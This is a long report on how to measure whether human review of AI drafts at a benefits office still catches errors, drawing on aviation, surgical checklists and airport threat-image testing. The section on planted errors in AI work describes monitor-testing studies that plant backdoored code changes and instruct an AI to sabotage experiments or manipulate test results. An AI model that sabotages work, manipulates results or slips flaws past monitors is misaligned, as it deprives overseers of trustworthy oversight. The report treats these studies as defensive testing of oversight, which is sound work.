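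Alternating weeks was a sensible test because it compared two checkers on similar aircraft. It was a better basis for returning the authority than the FAA had for an attempt in 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the FAA had no objective criteria for that attempt and was relying on three inspections for the 787. Similar findings from the two checkers, however, don't show that either finds most defects. Boeing's staff also knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would compare the results.

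A final inspection can miss a fault even when the inspector is independent and has full authority. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. FAA staff had been issuing every certificate for new MAX aircraft since 2019, so the check was as independent of Boeing as the FAA could make it. But Boeing workers had removed the plug during a repair without recording it, and the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been.

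### Fixed procedure: surgical checklists

A fixed procedure makes people carry out the same steps however busy or confident they are. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The surgical team pauses to go through it in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, they confirm the patient's identity, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, and make sure nobody has left a sponge inside.

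*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist, and found that deaths fell by nearly half. Many health systems, including Ontario's, then made the checklist compulsory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted it, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

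| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | More than 200,000 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The margin of error in Ontario's result runs from a fall in deaths of about 20% to a rise of about 3%, so the result does not prove that the checklist had no effect. If the small fall the study found was real, the checklist prevented one death in roughly 1,700 operations, which would be worthwhile for a procedure that takes a few minutes. But the study does rule out a fall of nearly half in Ontario.

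One explanation is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing the work, as the surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an editorial published with the study. Ontario's hospitals had to report how often they used the checklist and reported using it in nearly all operations, but nobody watched to see whether the whole team stopped and listened. The hospitals in the 2009 study, by contrast, had volunteered, and the researchers helped them introduce the checklist.

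Another possible explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other improvements or of being studied. A third is that teams that already give antibiotics on time and confirm the patient's identity gain little from a reminder. In the 2009 study, deaths fell mainly in hospitals in poorer countries, and the change in richer ones was not statistically significant.

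These interpretations can all be partly true. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a trial in Norway that introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, and found fewer complications but no significant overall fall in deaths. This suggests that the checklist can work in a rich country when staff use it properly, and that requiring it and collecting the forms achieves much less. The three-month periods in Ontario may also have been too short for teams to learn it.

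For the benefits office, the number of completed checklists would be as weak a measure as the number of approved drafts.

### How AI outputs differ

These industries have more people for each item they check than the benefits office does. The Ontario study covered more than 1,000 operations a day, and several trained people attended each one for an hour or more. The benefits office has 20 reviewers for its 1,000 drafts a day. It could not put a second person on every file without doubling its staff, so it would have to choose which files get one based on the harm an error could cause, as nuclear sites do.

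People in these fields also know more about how things go wrong than people who check AI outputs do. A valve is either open or shut, and the surgical checklist covers mistakes that surgeons had been making for generations. An AI system can handle a difficult rule well but misread a payslip that any clerk would read correctly, and no list written in advance will cover every error of that kind.

These industries also change their designs slowly. The FAA says that certifying a modified aircraft type typically takes three to five years, and a new one five to nine. In three to five years, a supplier that updated its AI model every quarter would release 12 to 20 versions. Regulation is slow too. According to Rasmussen, American agencies typically needed six to ten years to write a detailed safety rule, which was already too slow for industry in 1997, and the agencies came to rely more on a general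 duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards.

The contrast between aviation and AI has limits, because the 737 MAX failed where it most resembled an AI system. MCAS was new software in an old design and behaved in a way pilots did not expect. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in existing aircraft. Aviation's excellent record comes largely from handling faults it has met before, and its check failed when the fault was unfamiliar.

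### Which protections still work

Independence works for any part of a draft that can be checked against something definite, such as the income, the arithmetic or the cited regulations. Entering the income from the payslip before seeing the draft is already a small independent verification. For refusals and cuts, the office could also have reviewers work out the award from the file before seeing the AI's answer. This would fit within their 8,000 minutes if it can be done in the 20 minutes the office considered giving each of these 200 drafts. Independence helps less with a judgment such as whether a reply to a patient is kind enough, because two careful people can disagree and both be right.

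The authority to stop work transfers best to AI, because it works even when nobody predicted the fault. It has to cover the whole system as well as individual drafts. Suppose an update makes the model ignore the carer's exception for all 30 carers who apply each day. Reviewers who catch 70% of these errors correct 21, or about one each. Each reviewer fixes what looks like an isolated mistake, while nine carers a day are underpaid. When every aircraft of a type shares a fault, aviation regulators ground the type. The office's equivalent is a named person who receives every correction, has no output target, and can restore the previous version of the model the same afternoon. If that person works for the supplier, they have the same conflict of interest as Boeing's authorized representatives, who did checks for the regulator while employed by Boeing.

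A fixed procedure needs more maintenance for AI than for surgery. A list of the model's known errors starts to go out of date when the model is next updated, and reviewers who trust an old list may look in the wrong places. Steps based on the law and the file, such as reading the documents the draft did not use, last longer because they don't depend on how the model fails. Each list should have an owner who revises it after every update, just as aviation's rules for qualifying tools call for a new analysis when a tool changes.

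NASA lacked the protection of a fixed standard, but the office could easily adopt one. It can write down that a check takes eight minutes and that a reviewer handles no more than 50 drafts a day, then compare every later quarter with those numbers. If the office has good reasons to change them, someone should make that decision openly, state how many more errors the office expects to miss, and set a date on which the old standard returns unless someone renews the change. Under this rule, the office in the first example would have noticed within a year that its checks had become almost a fifth shorter.

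Software also allows a check that aircraft makers and surgeons don't have. Before accepting an update, the office can run last month's 20,000 claims through the new version overnight and compare the results with the old ones. If the decision or the amount changes in 1% of them, reviewers have 200 files to read, which takes about 27 hours of staff time at eight minutes each. If the update dropped an exception, most of the effects would appear in those files. The comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, including any that were in the system from the start.

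## Measuring whether a check still works

The benefits office's correction records can't show whether its check still works. A fall from 28 corrections a day to 14 could mean that the AI is making half as many errors, and that only 6 wrong decisions a day get past reviewers. It could also mean that reviewers are catching half as many errors as before, and that 26 get past them.

Other routine figures can be equally uninformative because, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, overloaded reviewers go on approving work as usual. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test of AI agent monitoring on made-up bundles of financial audit documents. The 100 bundles with a planted error were statistically indistinguishable from the clean ones, and the researchers could show this only because they knew where the errors were.

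### Sampling decisions that passed the check

The office can draw a random sample of the decisions its reviewers have approved and have someone examine each one again. If a share p of approved decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants a sample so large that this would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

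n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

If 1% of approved decisions are wrong, the office needs to re-examine 299 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The costs below assume that each re-examination takes 20 minutes of staff time, which costs $15.

| Share of approved decisions that are wrong | Cases needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $885 |
| 1% | 299 | $4,485 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | $22,455 |

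The office spends about $120,000 a month on its standard check, so re-examining 299 cases a month would add less than 4% to that cost. If the examiner finds no errors in them, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of its approved decisions are wrong. The sample would contain about two errors on average if 6 a day get past the check, and about eight if 26 do, so the office could usually tell the two situations apart.

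The sample has to be random because the formula assumes every approved decision is equally likely to be in it. A supervisor who picks the files may choose tidy ones, and a sample of complaints will contain far more errors than the office's ordinary work. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) makes the general point that valid statistical conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, which means selection by chance. Software should draw the sample after reviewers have finished, so that they can't take extra care with the sampled files.

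Only about nine of the 299 cases would come from carers. The office would have to sample carers' claims separately to measure its error rate on them. At 30 of these claims a day, collecting 299 would take ten working days.

The person who examines the sample should not see the first reviewer's verdict, for the same reason that a nurse should not hear a colleague's answer before checking a dose. Hiding the verdict is difficult because the examiner knows that every decision in the sample was approved. The office can mix in some drafts that reviewers rejected, with the original errors restored, so that the examiner cannot assume approval. These drafts also test how well the examiner finds errors. The formula is correct only if the examiner finds every error. If the examiner finds 70% of them, the office needs 427 cases instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one.

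### Planting known errors

Sampling shows how many errors escaped, while planted errors show what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose the office hides 50 known errors among its drafts over a month of 20 working days, two or three a day, and reviewers catch 30 of them. Their detection rate is then about 60%. If they also correct 24 real errors on an average day, the number of real errors present each day is roughly

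24 ÷ 0.60 = 40,

and 16 of them escape.

With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from roughly 46% to 72%, so anywhere from 9 to 28 errors could be escaping each day. The interval includes 70%, so the office can't yet tell whether its check has weakened. If it planted 300 errors and reviewers caught 180, the interval would narrow to between 54% and 65%.

This calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, the 24 corrections imply 60 real errors a day, and reviewers miss 36 of them instead of 16. An office could easily make this mistake by planting wrong income figures, which are simple to invent, when many of its real errors are omitted exceptions.

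The types of error used to test a check can affect how well it appears to work. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems to review. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. A test without omissions would have made the systems look better. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers, and he did not count false alarms.

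The office can make its planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. Errors that reviewers caught are a poor source if used alone, since reviewers have shown that they can find them. Errors found in the sample of approved decisions or on appeal are harder to catch, because a reviewer has already missed them.

A planted error that reviewers miss must never reach a claimant. The payment system should hold back every draft with a planted error, even if a reviewer approves it, and return the original draft for an ordinary check. Checking 50 of these drafts a month, at eight minutes each, takes reviewers less than seven hours, although someone also has to prepare the errors.

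### Threat images at airports

Airports have used planted threats on a large scale for years. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to 1960s discussions of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

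Besides measuring detection, TIP is supposed to improve it by making threat images appear more often, since people miss more of what they seldom see. It also gives screeners feedback, which they would otherwise almost never get.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. They first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They split each screener's results at random into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. From this they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance rather than luck.

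While airport screeners were detecting fewer than 90% of the test images on average, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for a first indication. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8, and this took 214 tests on average over the four years. As the average detection rate rose, screeners' scores clustered near the top, and by the last six months even a reliability of 0.7 took 189 tests. Screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones once average detection approaches 90%.

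Buser and colleagues then compared screeners' scores on projected images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on projected images were more likely to catch the real items. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of projected images, so a screener who detects 90% of projected images probably detects fewer than 90% of real threats. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. The scores are therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many threats get through. They also leave out false alarms, which the airport's system did not record in a usable form.

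These results suggest that the benefits office should not rank its reviewers by how many planted errors they catch. With 50 planted errors a month shared among 20 reviewers, each reviewer would take more than three years to see 100, and the number actually needed depends on how much the reviewers differ. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommended pooling plenty of data before judging individuals.

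Pooled results can still show when a check weakens. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study of projected images in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. The office could compare the share of planted errors caught on busy and quiet days.

Airports don't rely on TIP alone. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who is used to projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no projected item. Similarly, a benefits reviewer who finds a planted error might barely read the original draft when it comes back.

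### Planted errors in AI work

Researchers have often planted errors in AI outputs for experiments, as Biro and colleagues did with messages to patients. Published examples of institutions doing this in their daily work are much harder to find. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for investigators, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. Even the best-designed system of checkpoints it found came without a test of whether analysts caught the AI's errors there.

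AI developers have begun to test their automated monitors. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that their organisation, Apollo Research, planted failures of varying severity in records of AI agents' work to see what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. The researchers know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

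Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Testing both together would expose failures that separate tests could miss, because reviewers can't catch a flaw in work that no monitor passes on to them. They note that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They expect such tests to overstate detection, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

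*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, in which researchers instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate test results and then count how often the organisation notices. An AI trying to avoid detection may produce harder cases than a person working from a list of typical mistakes. The paper rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate because it requires a separate copy of the working environment. A controlled experiment also doesn't measure how well oversight works day to day.

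In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that ordinary offices occasionally plant errors and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Anonymity matters because reviewers who expect punishment for missing a planted error may warn one another when they spot one.

### Reports of errors and near misses

Planted errors and samples can only reveal problems that someone thinks to plant or recognises. Staff notice others, such as a screen that cuts off the last line of a payslip, but they may not report them if doing so means admitting a mistake.

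In 1975, the FAA responded to the crash of TWA Flight 514 by inviting reports of near misses. According to General Aviation News (2012), nobody submitted one, because the FAA could take away a pilot's licence. The FAA had promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them, but *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes continuing misgivings about giving sensitive information to an enforcement agency. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976.

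The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the system protects people. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report that includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA time-stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy. It also removes anything else in the report that could identify those involved. The FAA does not ask for their identities, and a regulation forbids it to use the reports for enforcement. Accidents and crimes are exceptions, and NASA passes on those reports with the names attached.

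The FAA may still learn of the same incident from another source, such as a controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot meets several conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have reported the incident within 10 days, which the stamped strip proves. NASA says the analysts who read the reports may not have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

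The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received an average of 11,000 reports a month in early 2025, but this count doesn't measure how often incidents happen. It also depends on the share of incidents that people report, which nobody knows. The system would receive 20 reports if people reported 5% of 400 incidents or 10% of 200. The FAA advises against using the reports to determine trends, because many incidents go unreported and the willingness to report varies between groups. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also states that NASA does not verify the reports.

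In a smaller scheme for charter and business aviation, reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists winter weather, better safety and less willingness to report as possible reasons. ACSF's 2026 review treats trends in the two largest categories as meaningful because there are hundreds of reports each year. A large number of reports reduces random variation but doesn't correct for incidents that people don't report. The review's more cautious conclusion, that the data can direct attention but can't quantify a change in risk, is easier to defend.

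The benefits office would find anonymity harder to provide than NASA does. It has only 20 reviewers, its system records who approved each draft, and a wrong decision has to be traced so that the claimant gets the right payment. A body serving many offices could receive the reports and pass on the claim number without naming the reporter. The office would also have to promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report promptly. If reports then rose from 5 a month to 20, managers should probably take this as a sign of trust before concluding that the work had got worse.

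### What cheap signals can show

Most offices already have figures that are easy to collect, such as the share of drafts that reviewers approve. The UK's data protection regulator has said monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show they have really assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

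An approval rate means little unless the share of wrong drafts is also known. At the benefits office, where 4% of drafts are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 96% of drafts and a reviewer who read nothing would approve 100%. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors corrects 1.4 of the day's 50 drafts on average, but will correct none on about one day in four. The chance of a full week without a correction is less than one in 1,000. If the AI's error rate had fallen to 0.2%, however, that chance would be about 70%.

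Reviewers can also improve each of these figures without checking anything:

| Signal | What may be a warning | How staff can satisfy it without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Weeks without a rejection | Send back a few harmless drafts |
| Edit rate | Almost no changes | Reword a sentence |
| Minutes per case | Times too short to open the file | Leave the file open |
| Reasons for overruling the AI | The same reason every time | Vary the choice from the menu |
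| Cases passed to a supervisor | None for months | Pass on awkward files unread |

Some people will do these things without meaning to deceive anyone. At least four physicians in Biro's experiment edited a draft and left a serious error in it.

Extreme values are more informative than normal ones. Nobody can read a nine-document file in 30 seconds, so an approval that fast is good evidence that the reviewer didn't check it. An approval after eight minutes could follow a careful check or a phone call. Managers should therefore use these signals to decide where to sample work and plant errors. They shouldn't turn the signals into targets, because that would give staff a reason to produce normal-looking figures.

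Some proposed signals measure the quality of reviewers' judgment. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends examining whether reviewers' decisions to overrule a system were good and whether they changed the outcome. Coney would ask reviewers how confident they are and compare their confidence with their accuracy. High confidence with low accuracy would suggest too much trust in the system, but measuring accuracy requires planted errors or a second examination.

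### Acting on the results

A measurement protects claimants only if the office acts on a bad result. The office could decide in advance that if reviewers catch fewer than 30 of the 50 errors planted in a month (60%), it will cut its intake from 1,000 drafts a day to 600.

This rule would be reasonably accurate. If the true detection rate is still 70%, reviewers will fall below the floor by chance in about one month in 20. If the rate has dropped to 50%, they will fall below it in about nine months out of ten. The rule is less sensitive to a small decline, and the month in which reviewers caught exactly 30 would have narrowly passed.

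At a detection rate of 50%, 20 errors a day get past reviewers in 1,000 drafts. Reducing intake to 600 lowers this to 12 even if reviewers get no better, and they should improve because each draft now gets more than 13 minutes. But the other 400 claims a day have to wait or go to caseworkers who decide them without AI. That is a serious burden on people who need the money, and a reason to prefer a narrower response where the results support one. If most of the missed errors were omitted exceptions, the office could stop using AI only for claims in which an exception might apply.

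Airports usually respond to low detection rates by acting on the individual screener. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose threat image projection (TIP) detection rate falls below a threshold, and many must pass a new certification before returning to the X-ray machine. Retraining makes sense when one person performs worse than colleagues under the same conditions, but it won't help much when all 20 reviewers have too little time.

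The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on auditing AI, expects organisations to document their sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance before testing, and to report the results to senior management. It only suggests that they consider switching to manual review when automated decisions fall below the acceptable level. Deciding the consequence in advance makes it less likely that the standard will be lowered later, because a manager who has just seen a result of 55% will be tempted to decide that 55% is enough.

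The detection rate should not be the only trigger. If the AI's error rate doubles to 8% and reviewers still catch 70% of errors, they will pass the test even though they miss 24 errors a day. The office therefore also needs a limit on the share of approved decisions in its random sample that are wrong, for example 2%.

The office can also use each measurement to check the other. A manager who wants to avoid a cut in intake could plant errors that are easy to find. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors and correct 24 real ones a day. Fewer than 3 real errors a day should escape, or about 0.3% of decisions. If the random sample shows that 1.6% of approved decisions are wrong, about 16 are escaping, and the office should replace its planted errors with harder ones before relying on the 90% figure.
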